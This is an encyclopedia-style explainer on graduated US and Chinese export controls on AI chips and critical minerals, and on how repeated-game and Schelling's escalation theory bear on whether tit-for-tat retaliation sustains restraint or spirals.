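# Graduated technology restrictions and escalation control between rival AI powers

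## What a graduated technology restriction is

A graduated technology restriction is a limit on trade in a technology or material that a government can tighten or loosen in steps short of a full ban. The United States applies such limits to sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to Chinese firms. China applies them to gallium, germanium and the rare earths, a group of seventeen metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. Most of these limits are export controls, under which the seller's government decides what firms may sell abroad, to whom and for what use.

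The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, and China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) run their countries' export control systems. Export controls are much older than the rivalry over artificial intelligence (AI), and for most of their history governments used them to keep weapons technology from spreading. In recent years the United States and China have used them against each other, each tightening, loosening or suspending its rules in response to the other's. As of December 2026, both countries have suspended some of their broadest rules until January 2027.

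### What a government can adjust

The most obvious choice in designing a graduated restriction is which goods to cover. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued Announcement 46 in December 2024. Its clause on exports to the United States covers gallium, germanium, antimony, graphite, and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond, but does not cover, for example, copper.

Chips need something finer than a list of names, because a manufacturer can always bring out a new model. BIS therefore uses technical thresholds. The main one is total processing performance (TPP), which Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give as

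TPP = 2 × M × b

where M is the number of multiply-and-add operations that the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that manages 150 trillion such operations on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is where BIS drew the line in October 2022. That first rule caught a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, slowed the data link on one of its models and went on selling it in China until BIS closed the gap in 2023.

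A government can ban an export or require a licence for it, and one clause of Announcement 46 does both. According to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), the clause rules out exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials "in principle", but graphite may still go to American buyers after stricter checks on who will use it and for what. Licences can also carry conditions. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell a fairly powerful chip, the H200, to approved customers, on condition that the government collected a 25 percent fee on the sales.

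A control can also target specific buyers. Under the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, since suspended, any company at least half owned by firms on a US blacklist was automatically subject to the same restrictions as its owners (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

Restrictions can also reach into third countries. A Chinese company that cannot import an American chip may be able to rent time on one in a data centre in another country, and US rules did not prevent this until November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. That equals 2,500 chips at the 4,800 TPP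 threshold, so the requirement does not cover small customers.

At the end of 2026, duration is the setting governments use most. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the Affiliates Rule for one year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) added two months, to 10 January 2027. MOFCOM did much the same with the minerals clause of Announcement 46, which is suspended until 27 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China also added two months to its suspension of the rare-earth rules it announced in October 2025.

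Governments can also tighten or loosen a restriction by changing how fast officials process licence applications, which no rulebook specifies. *Export Controls Beyond Security*, Mariani's brief on the use of such controls in geopolitics, describes the situation after the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in May 2026. US officials said that China was issuing rare-earth licences as agreed, but American buyers continued to complain that it was stalling. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay is deliberate or the licensing office is overworked, and a government needs to know which before it responds to the delay as a hostile move.

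### The American tools

The US system rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out through regulations. BIS's main instrument against individual firms is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. BIS uses it for organisations that it reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, generally decides on additions and removals, and a listed firm may apply to be removed. Listing is graduated because each entry specifies which goods need a licence and how strictly officials will review applications. By Mariani's count, the list grew from fewer than 1,000 entries in 2019 to roughly 3,300 in March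 2025.

Two rules extend US control to goods made in other countries. Under the first, the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product generally falls under US control if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. A $10 million machine with $2 million of such parts is below this limit and can go to China. The limit is 10 percent for a few embargoed destinations. Some goods have no minimum, so a single American integrated circuit can bring certain foreign chipmaking machines bound for China under US control.

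The foreign direct product rule applies to goods because of how they were made, regardless of what they contain. A chip with no American parts still falls under US control if it is going to a destination or buyer the rule covers and a foreign factory made it with specified US technology or software, or with essential equipment derived from such technology. BIS widened the rule in 2020, when its main target was the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, to require licences for foreign-made chips bound for listed firms. Mariani notes that this affected manufacturers in Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

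The quickest tool is a letter in which the Bureau of Industry and Security informs a single exporter that a particular customer, or under similar powers a particular product, now requires a licence. Trade lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and the bureau can send one without first issuing a public rule. NVIDIA (2025) disclosed that on 9 April 2025 the government told the company it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip it had designed largely for export, in China. Five days later officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025).

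### The Chinese tools

China's system is younger and, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, closely follows the American model. It is based on the National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), which took effect in December 2020. The law requires a licence to export any good on a control list, including dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. With approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, officials may also impose temporary controls on unlisted goods for up to two years at a time. They may ban exports of a controlled good altogether, or only to a particular country, organisation or person. Article 48 allows China to take countermeasures against any country that harms its security or interests "by abusing export control measures".

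The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) provides for finer gradations. A single-item licence allows one export to one user and lasts at most a year, while a general licence allows repeated exports to one or more users for up to three years. MOFCOM has 45 working days to decide on an application, not counting time spent consulting experts or inspecting a site. The deadline does not apply when a case needs the State Council's approval. MOFCOM can put a foreign buyer that fails to cooperate with checks on a watchlist, which rules out general licences for exports to that buyer and removes the deadline for deciding on other applications. Placement on a stricter list can stop the buyer's purchases entirely.

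MOFCOM therefore has many options between open trade and a ban. It can also ease restrictions. *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs on the truce of November 2025, reports that China was to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. Article 49 of the regulation is a counterpart to the two American rules on foreign-made goods. It lets MOFCOM control products that foreign firms make with specified Chinese materials or technology.

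### Who holds which chokepoint

A restriction has little effect if the buyer can find another supplier. It works best at a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain that one state controls and others cannot quickly replace. The Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) places China's chokepoints upstream, in raw materials, and US chokepoints downstream in the same supply chain, in advanced technology.

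The American end consists of chip design, the software engineers use to lay out a chip's circuits, and the machines that manufacture it. The United States shares control of this end with other countries. The Dutch firm ASML, for instance, makes the lithography equipment that prints circuits onto silicon, and CSIS notes that BIS asserted authority over ASML's machines until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls.

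AI developers depend on these products because training and running a model consists largely of multiplying huge arrays of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip Nvidia sells, do many of these multiplications at once, which makes them far more efficient for this work than ordinary processors. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large models doubles every six to ten months. China makes AI chips, and Huawei's best come close to the H200 in performance, but making enough of them is harder. The same paper puts Huawei's production capacity at 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and projects that it will fall to 2.2 percent in 2027.

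According to the Carnegie Endowment, China supplies more than half of US demand for 24 critical minerals and more than 90 percent of US demand for rare earths. Its control over supply comes from refining as well as mining. Gallium and germanium are used in semiconductors and high-speed circuits. Gallium is especially hard to replace, while germanium is more likely to have alternative sources, in Canada and the United States. Some rare-earth compounds are also used in chipmaking, though many of the best-known uses of rare earths are in other products, such as magnets for drones, fighter jets and electric cars.

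A GPU shortage directly limits AI developers' computing capacity, while a gallium shortage affects AI only through the factories that use gallium, and only once their stocks run down. A gallium shortage also affects many industries unrelated to AI, which gives China leverage over people whom a chip control would not affect.

### Denial, coercion and signalling

Governments restrict exports for at least three purposes. Denial means restricting a good to keep a rival from gaining a capability, whatever the rival does in return. Coercion means restricting a good, or threatening to, in order to change the rival's behaviour, and offering relief if it complies. A restriction can also signal a government's intentions, for example that it will go further if pressed or that it would rather stop.

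The H20 letter served all three purposes within a few months. Officials justified it to Nvidia by saying the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, which is an argument for denial. By June 2025, according to CSIS, licensed H20 sales had become part of a bargain in which China promised to issue rare-earth licences. And because the H20 was within the published thresholds, Beijing could take the letter as a sign that staying below an American threshold no longer guaranteed supply.

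The purposes are easier to distinguish in Announcement 46. Its first clause bans exports of dual-use goods to US military users, and China has kept it in force throughout the truce, as one would expect if its purpose were denial. China has suspended the minerals clause and extended that suspension. In the state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, said the latest extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". His comment is better evidence of how Beijing wants Washington to read the extension than of why Beijing made it.

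A government's response to a restriction depends on what it thinks the restriction is for. If it sees coercion, it can ask what concession would bring relief. A government that sees an attempt to deny it technology will expect no concession to help, and so has good reason to build substitutes and look for leverage of its own. The two sides may also describe a restriction's purpose very differently. US officials presented the October 2022 chip rules as a military necessity, while Beijing, according to CSIS, saw them as an attempt to hobble China's technological rise.

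CSIS argues that governments should keep restrictions meant for security separate from those meant for bargaining. Once Washington trades away a measure it had called essential to security, rivals and allies have good reason to doubt the next such claim. That seems right about credibility, but a control that no concession can loosen gives the rival no incentive to hold back.

### Reversible in law and in practice

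On paper, most of these steps are easy to undo. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is especially easy to reverse, because the rule's provisions return automatically when the suspension expires. As a result, the restriction will tighten in January 2027 unless BIS acts to prevent that escalation.

Lifting a restriction may not undo its effects. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on unsold H20 chips and purchase commitments in the quarter when the letter arrived, and a later licence could not restore its Chinese customers' confidence in the supply. The United States cut off China's access to chip-design software in 2025 and restored it within weeks, but according to CSIS, Beijing had already shifted funding to domestic suppliers and its sense of urgency did not fade.

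Loosening a restriction can be just as hard to reverse. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that allowing H200 exports cut the gap in TPP between the best chip available in the United States and the best exportable one from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Washington could withdraw that permission in a day, but any chips already delivered would keep running.

A government that responds to a restriction with one of its own therefore cannot count on returning to its original position, even if both sides later repeal all their restrictions. Twice in 2025, the United States and China responded to each other's controls with new ones, then pulled back and agreed to a pause. What determines whether retaliating in kind ends an exchange or escalates it?

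## When replying in kind sustains restraint: repeated-game theory

Game theorists usually study retaliation in kind with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by acting against the other, although both would gain if neither did. When the game is applied to technology restrictions, each government chooses in every round either to restrict or to show restraint, which means adding no new restriction. The table gives the standard payoffs for one round, with a government's own score first and its rival's second.

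| | Rival shows restraint | Rival restricts |
|---|---|---|
| **Government shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Government restricts** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both governments hold back, each gets 3, the reward (R). If only one restricts, it gets 5, the temptation payoff (T), because it hampers its rival and keeps its own supplies. The rival gets 0, the sucker's payoff (S). If both restrict, each gets 1, the penalty (P). Restricting gives a government a higher payoff whatever its rival does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so in a single round both restrict and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back.

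Repetition changes this, because a government can respond to what its rival did last time. The best-known way to do so is tit-for-tat, which begins with restraint and then copies the other side's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous around 1980, when it won both of the tournaments he ran between computer programs playing the game. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the reruns, so its original win was not just luck. The other entries did favor it, though, because entrants knew how the first tournament had gone and many wrote programs that would cooperate with tit-for-tat.

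### How much the future has to count

Doing well against dozens of programs doesn't guarantee that tit-for-tat will keep one rival in check. For that, it has to be an equilibrium, meaning that a government facing it can't gain by doing anything else. This depends on the discount factor, w, the weight between 0 and 1 that a government gives to the next round relative to the present one. The weight reflects both the government's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. If only that chance matters, the game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997, *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*).

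A government facing tit-for-tat has three policies worth comparing, because its rival remembers only the last move:

- Constant restraint is worth R + wR + w²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − w).
- Constant restriction is worth T once and P ever after, or T + wP/(1 − w).
- Alternating between restriction and restraint is worth (T + wS)/(1 − w²).

Constant restraint is at least as good as constant restriction if w is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 with these payoffs. It is at least as good as alternating if w is at least (T − R)/(R − S), or 2/3. Both conditions have to hold, so the threshold is 2/3. At w = 0.6, constant restraint is worth 7.5 and constant restriction 6.5, but alternating is worth 7.8. A government that impatient would restrict, show restraint while its rival retaliates, and then restrict again.

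The patience that makes tit-for-tat work as a deterrent also gives a government a reason not to retaliate. Suppose the rival has just restricted and w is above 2/3. If both sides keep copying each other, they take turns restricting, which is worth less than letting the move pass and returning to mutual restraint. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that tit-for-tat is not stable in the stricter sense that covers play after a mistake.

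### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

Governments make mistakes and misread each other, and game theorists call both noise. A backlog at a licensing office can look like a deliberate restriction, and an agency may issue a rule that its leaders didn't mean as a provocation.

Suppose that each government does the opposite of what it intends 5 percent of the time, and let c be the share of rounds in which it shows restraint in the long run. A government using tit-for-tat shows restraint 95 percent of the time after its rival's restraint and 5 percent of the time after a restriction. If both sides play this way, then

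c = 0.95c + 0.05(1 − c)

which gives 0.1c = 0.05, so c is 0.5. Two governments that both prefer peace, and would both start with it, show restraint half the time. Their average score falls from 3 to 2.25.

The error rate cancels out of this calculation, so a rate of 1 percent also leads to 50 percent restraint. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that the performance of tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. A lower error rate does slow the decline, half of which takes about seven rounds at 5 percent and about 34 at 1 percent. If two governments make three or four moves a year, half the decline could take about a decade at the 1 percent rate.

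But errors between rivals probably run mostly one way, because officials may mistake a delay for an attack but seldom mistake an attack for a favour. If restraint looks like a restriction 5 percent of the time and the reverse never happens, the equation becomes c = 0.95c, whose only solution is zero. Two tit-for-tat players would then end up restricting each other permanently.

Knight and colleagues also reran the tournament with a 1 percent chance of error in each move. Average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent, and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. They caution that the comparison is a little unfair, since the original entrants might have built in error correction if the rules had mentioned errors.

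### Forgiveness and contrition

Molander's remedy was to let some hostile moves pass at random. Later writers called this generous tit-for-tat. Suppose each government forgives a third of its rival's restrictions. After a restriction it now shows restraint 35 percent of the time, made up of 1/3 × 0.95 from the moves it means to forgive and 2/3 × 0.05 from failed attempts to retaliate. The equation becomes

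c = 0.95c + 0.35(1 − c)

so 0.4c = 0.35, and c is 87.5 percent. The average score recovers to 2.86. Forgiveness works nearly as well if errors only ever make restraint look hostile, in which case restraint settles at 86 percent instead of zero.

The more often a government forgives, the easier it is to exploit. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives the limit on forgiveness, for players who weigh the future as heavily as the present, as the smaller of (2R − S − T)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), which here are 1/3 and 1/2. When a government forgives a third of the time, a rival gains nothing by alternating between restriction and restraint. The rival earns 5 when it restricts. In the next round, when it shows restraint, it earns 3 if it has been forgiven and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. The two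 rounds average 3, the same as constant restraint. If the government forgave more often, alternating would earn more than constant restraint.

The ceiling on forgiveness is lower for governments that discount the future. Ignoring further errors, a rival gains nothing by restricting if w(1 − q) is at least 2/3, where q is the share of hostile moves that a government forgives. The government can therefore forgive up to 26 percent of hostile moves at w = 0.9, but only 5 percent at w = 0.7. Impatient governments have little room for the forgiveness that would protect them from the effects of their own errors.

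There is some evidence that generous strategies can become established among hostile ones. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe a simulation in which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund set 99 random strategies and one close to tit-for-tat against each other, with successful strategies growing more common. Strategies that nearly always defected, the equivalent of restricting, took over first. The near copy of tit-for-tat then displaced them, before losing out to the strategy closest to forgiving a third of defections. In a mathematical version with three types of player, Núñez Rodríguez and Neves prove that the generous type can drive out the other two from some starting mixes, provided it isn't too forgiving.

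Forgiveness lowers a player's score against a rival that restricts in every round. A tit-for-tat player averages 1 point a round in the long run, while one who forgives a third of the time averages 0.67 and raises the rival's average from 1 to 2.33. Molander wrote that some generosity is possible without the risk of exploitation, which is right in the sense that the rival would still earn more, 3 points a round, through restraint. That offers little protection against a rival that restricts for the sake of denial and isn't trying to maximise this score.

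The tournament results also complicate the case for generosity. In the noisy rerun by Knight and colleagues, the winning program cooperated 61 percent of the time, slightly less than the average, which they take as a sign that programs do better by being a bit less cooperative than the field. But a program can do badly against some opponents in a tournament and make up for it by exploiting others. Two governments facing only each other can't make up their losses elsewhere, so the calculation for a pair of players seems the better guide.

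A player can make up for its own mistakes instead of forgiving the other side's. Contrite tit-for-tat does this by tracking who is in good standing. As Boerlijst and colleagues set out the rules, a player loses good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. A player who retaliates against someone in bad standing keeps its own good standing. If one government restricts by mistake, its rival restricts once in return, the first government does not retaliate, and both return to restraint after two rounds.

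Contrite strategies depend on both sides agreeing about what happened. If Washington wrongly believes that Beijing has broken a promise, it retaliates and thinks it is justified. Beijing sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates, also thinking it is justified. Each side believes the other started it, so each waits for the other to apologize. Boerlijst and colleagues show that after a single misreading of this kind, two contrite players go on retaliating in turn, just as two tit-for-tat players would. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, a paper on rivals with conflicting historical narratives, points out that standard models of cooperation assume the history of the game is common knowledge.

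A strategy called Pavlov recovers from misreadings. A Pavlov player cooperates if both sides made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise, so after a mistake both sides defect once and then return to cooperating. But Boerlijst and colleagues find that Pavlov resists other strategies only if T + wP is less than R + wR, and with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the discount factor w would have to be above 1. A Pavlov player also offers restraint every other round to a rival that always restricts, and so averages only 0.5 per round.

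The best remedy depends on the other player. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity is highly effective against players who have not adapted to noise, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster once they have. Governments also tend to move in turn, each seeing the other's latest step before it acts. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) examines this alternating game with errors, covering every strategy that a machine with one or two internal states can run. One equilibrium is an alliance of cooperative strategies. The most common strategy in the alliance retaliates once, then tries to restore cooperation even if the other side has defected again.

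For export controls, generosity looks more practical than contrition because a government can decide alone to leave a hostile step unanswered. Contrition requires it to admit that it was at fault and then publicly accept retaliation.

### Replies by degree

So far each move has been all or nothing, but governments can also choose how strongly to reply. The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races along these lines in the first half of the twentieth century, and the same kind of equation works for trade restrictions. Let x be the level of US restrictions and y the level of Chinese ones. Each government sets its next level in response to the other's:

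x′ = g + k·y

y′ = h + l·x

Here g and h are the restrictions that each government would impose even if the other imposed none. The slopes k and l are the amounts that the United States and China, respectively, add for each unit of restriction they face. If the United States adds one unit, China adds l units in reply, and the United States then adds another k·l units. The exchange settles only if k·l is below 1, because otherwise the rounds of replies don't shrink.

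If k = 0.8 and l = 0.9, a US increase of 10 units leads to a Chinese increase of 9, then a US increase of 7.2, a Chinese increase of 6.5, and so on. The increases die out because k·l is 0.72, which is less than 1, but restrictions don't return to zero. If g and h are both 1, US restrictions settle at (g + k·h)/(1 − k·l), which is about 6.4, and Chinese ones at about 6.8. Each government ends up with more than six times the restrictions it would have chosen on its own, even though it answered each of the other's increases with a smaller one.

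Now suppose that each side overestimates the other's restrictions by 20 percent, so that it sees a restriction of 10 units as one of 12. The slopes become 0.96 and 1.08, their product is about 1.04, and the exchange spirals. An initial increase of 10 units comes back as 10.4 after one full exchange and takes about 19 exchanges to double. Because the early growth is so slow, officials could easily mistake it for ordinary friction.

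In this example, the exchange spirals once both sides over-read by more than about 18 percent, or one side alone by more than about 39 percent. Smaller misreadings still do harm. At 15 percent on each side the exchange settles, but the US level ends up at about 40 instead of 6.4. A rivalry that avoids a spiral can therefore still settle close to a complete ban.

If each side copies the other exactly, both slopes are 1 and so is their product. A disturbance then neither grows nor fades, as when two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating over a single mistake. A government that wants the exchange to fade should use a graduated form of generosity, replying with slightly less than it received.

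When one government restricts gallium and the other responds by restricting chips, it is unclear what counts as responding with "less". Any scale for comparing the two restrictions is arbitrary, and changing the scale changes both slopes, k and l. Their product stays the same, because any change of scale that raises k lowers l by the same factor. In principle, an observer could therefore tell whether an exchange is growing by comparing each government's latest move with its own previous one, without deciding how gallium restrictions compare with chip restrictions.

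The model treats governments as only reacting, and so leaves out officials' ability to look ahead. It also omits the limit that a real spiral would eventually reach, since restrictions can't go beyond a complete ban. Its slopes are fixed, but real ones can change with a new administration or with the fears described in political scientists' "spiral model".

### When a state cannot see the rival's move

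A rival that hides hostile moves among innocent ones is a harder problem than random errors. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied this problem in 1984 for cartels, groups of firms that agree to hold back output and keep prices high. A firm in their model sees the market price but not what the other firms produce, so when the price falls it can't tell whether demand was weak or somebody cheated. The cartel can survive if all the firms respond to a low price by competing fully for a set time and then going back to the agreement. In equilibrium, nobody cheats and every low price is due to weak demand, but the firms still have to respond this way because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

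To apply the same reasoning to the payoffs above, suppose that w is 0.9 and both governments watch a public indicator, such as the number of export licences issued. The indicator looks bad 5 percent of the time when both show restraint and 50 percent of the time when one is secretly restricting. Whenever it looks bad, both restrict openly for a fixed number of rounds. A government that restricts secretly gains 2 points immediately. If the punishment lasts three rounds, the added risk of triggering it lowers that government's expected payoff by 1.96 points, slightly too little to deter. Four rounds lower it by 2.41 points, which is enough. The two governments will then spend about a sixth of the time restricting each other, even though neither has cheated.

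If a secret restriction makes the indicator look bad only 20 percent of the time, no punishment is long enough to deter it, because the cheat would lose just 1.86 points even if mutual restriction were permanent. This suggests that governments will find it easier to hold each other to restraint in their published rules than in how fast they process licences. The 2026 dispute over whether China was stalling on rare-earth licences was about processing speed.

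George Downs and David Rocke studied the problem in arms races in the late 1980s, focusing on tacit bargaining, in which a state tries to influence its rival's policy through its own conduct instead of negotiation. A state that can only roughly observe its rival's arsenal has to decide how large an apparent build-up it will tolerate. A lower threshold leaves less room to cheat but punishes more innocent behaviour. Direct talks or inspections can make this choice easier by improving the evidence, which patience alone can't do.

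### Many possible outcomes

Even with perfect information and great patience, restraint is only one possible result. This follows from what game theorists call the folk theorem. In Boerlijst and colleagues' version, for endlessly repeated games, any feasible pair of average payoffs can be an equilibrium if each player gets more than the payoff it could guarantee itself, which is 1 in this game.

That covers some very unequal arrangements. The United States could restrict in every other round while China always showed restraint, giving the United States an average payoff of 4 and China 1.5. China would have reason to accept this if refusing meant mutual restriction and a payoff of 1 in every round from then on. Mutual restriction is also an equilibrium at any discount factor, since a government gains nothing by showing restraint toward a rival that always restricts. The theory can therefore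 show that restraint is possible, but it can't predict that two governments will reach it.

In *Great Power Rivalry in the 21st Century*, Löchel and Tang (2024) apply the repeated prisoner's dilemma to US-China competition, including chips and AI. For July 2018, when the tariff war began, they set the payoffs at 6 for temptation, 5 for mutual restraint, −3.4 for mutual restriction and −6.8 for the side that holds back alone. By the formulas above, tit-for-tat would sustain restraint at any discount factor over about 0.11. Almost any government is that patient, yet Löchel and Tang reasonably conclude that both countries defected. If these payoffs are right, impatience can't explain the defection. Perhaps the two governments were stuck in the equilibrium of mutual defection, or perhaps the payoffs are wrong. Löchel and Tang call their initial numbers arbitrary, so their model can't show which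 explanation is correct.

### Does the model fit an AI race?

The prisoner's dilemma requires both governments to prefer mutual restraint to mutual restriction, and a government pursuing denial may not. If Washington prefers mutual restriction to letting China buy advanced chips freely, then P is greater than R, the fraction (T − R)/(T − P) is greater than 1, and no discount factor is high enough to sustain restraint. Chinese retaliation could still hurt the United States, but there would be no agreement for tit-for-tat to sustain. The model fits coercion better, because a government that uses coercion wants a deal.

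The second requirement is that the rivalry last long enough for future responses to matter. An arms race can go on indefinitely, whereas a patent race ends when someone wins. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a model of technology races that combines the security fears of an arms race with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of a race to innovate. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race in which teams compete only once to build a transformative AI, so nobody can reward restraint later. Teams can gain speed by skimping on safety, and in this model the danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them.

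A belief that a decisive lead is near therefore works like a lower discount factor. At the threshold of 2/3, the game lasts three more rounds on average, so restraint depends on how many rounds fit in before the expected finish. Suppose a government expects the race to be decided in 18 months on average. If retaliation takes six months to hurt, only three rounds are left and restraint is barely sustainable. If it takes one month, 18 rounds are left and w is about 0.94. Faster retaliation can thus make up for a short horizon. The delay lasts until a restriction does damage, which for a mineral cutoff may be long after officials announce it.

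The temptation payoff is larger if restricting now might secure a lasting lead. Raising that payoff from 5 to 5.5 lifts the threshold from 0.67 to 0.83.

A growing lead also creates a commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) draws on Robert Powell's 2006 work, which showed how a shift in power can turn bargaining into conflict even when both sides have complete information. Suppose two states divide benefits worth 100 a year for ten years. The weaker state could secure 45 a year, or 450 in all, by forcing a confrontation now. If it waits, its rival will be strong enough from next year to take 90 a year, leaving it 10. Even if the rival gives it all 100 this year, waiting brings it only 190. The rival could promise to take less later, but nothing would make it keep its word once it is stronger.

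Patell and Guest apply this to the fear that the United States might use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states. They note that countries usually hold each other to their promises through repeated dealings, which works only if the others will still have a chance to respond. They write about preventive war, but the same logic applies to trade. A government that expects its mineral leverage to be worthless in a few years has a reason to use it now, even if its rival has done nothing new.

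A good counter-argument is that nobody knows when such a race would end, or whether it would. If both sides knew which round was the last, they would impose restrictions in it, since they would have no future cooperation to protect. They would then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. Axelrod (2000) observes that players who don't know when the game will end have an incentive and an opportunity to build cooperation on reciprocity. Patell and Guest add that rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use such an advantage against them. They may also expect to catch up. Each doubt lowers the amount of reassurance they need. Uncertainty also helps in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, where the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's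 capabilities.

How much uncertainty about the end date helps depends on how likely the end is each year. If a round lasts a year, a government that sees a 10 percent annual chance of a decisive finish has a discount factor of up to 0.9, and tit-for-tat can work. A government that puts the chance at 50 percent is just as unsure of the date, but its discount factor is at most 0.5, which is too low for tit-for-tat to restrain it.

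## Signals, thresholds and spirals: escalation theory

Unlike players in the prisoner's dilemma, who know what a hostile move is, governments have to interpret each other's moves. A new licence requirement could be a limited demand, a warning or the first stage of a ban, and a reply that suits one of these may be disastrous for another. American strategists and political scientists worked on this problem throughout the Cold War, when a misread signal could have led to nuclear war.

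### Deterring and compelling

The economist Thomas Schelling supplied much of the vocabulary of escalation theory. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep a rival from starting something, from what he called compellence, which aims to make it do something. China would be practicing deterrence if it threatened to cut off gallium exports in response to a new US chip rule, and compellence if it had already cut them off and offered to resume them once Washington withdrew a rule.

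Schelling's chapter *The Art of Commitment* explains why compellence is harder than deterrence. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent one needs a deadline that is long enough for the rival to comply and short enough that it has to. The demand is also harder to define, because "go back" doesn't specify how far, whereas "stop where you are" is clear. The rival must also believe that the pressure will end if it complies and that no second demand will follow. A deterring state proves its good faith every day by not carrying out its threat, but a compelling state has only its past record to show. Compliance also looks like submission, which makes the rival more reluctant to comply.

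Schelling saw an advantage in slow pressure. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until it withdrew. Cutting off supplies does "little the first day and not much more the second", so it never requires a violent response. But the French army had no other supplier, and Truman asked for one simple act. A state that has time to find substitutes and faces a vague demand is in a much stronger position.

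In her introduction to the 2020 edition of Schelling's book, Anne-Marie Slaughter observed that the Trump administration's tariffs on China followed his rules for compellence, with specific demands and threats tied to specific dates. The tariffs had produced concessions that China didn't stick to. She thought disputes over technology were far more complicated.

Language may add to the difficulty. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2017) notes that *weishe*, usually translated as "deterrence", often covers both deterrence and compellence in Chinese military texts. A Chinese official could sincerely call a measure deterrence when US officials see it as a demand.

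### Limits that both sides can see

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960, examines how rivals can settle on limits through tacit bargaining. It describes informal experiments in which people chose what they expected the other person to expect. Schelling asked 40 people to claim shares of $100 without talking to a partner, knowing that they would get nothing if the two claims added up to more than $100. Thirty-six claimed $50. He asked others to play commanders who had to draw the same boundary on a map or else fight. Of 45 people, 28 drew it along the river, and the rest scattered their lines across the map.

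Schelling concluded that tacit limits have to differ in kind from the alternatives, not just in degree. Someone who has demanded 60 percent and comes down to 50 can hold there, but at 49 the other side will expect further concessions. In the Second World War both sides refrained from using poison gas on the battlefield. Allowing "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, which enemies could hardly have settled without talking.

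By this standard, a chip-performance threshold is a poor limit. Nothing distinguishes a total processing performance of 4,800 from 4,700 or 5,000 except that BIS chose it. An arbitrary line can still work if everyone knows it, as the 38th parallel did in Korea, and 4,800 might have become such a line if both sides had left it alone for years. Instead, BIS rewrote the rule in 2023, and its H20 letter in 2025 bypassed the published thresholds.

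Complicated rules make it harder to reach agreement without talking. Schelling asked pairs of people to divide a $25 tax without communicating, telling them only that one earned $100 and the other $150. Most split it $10 to $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most fell back on equal shares because the extra facts obscured the obvious answer. Export rules that combine processing power, data-link speed and the buyer's ownership may have the same effect.

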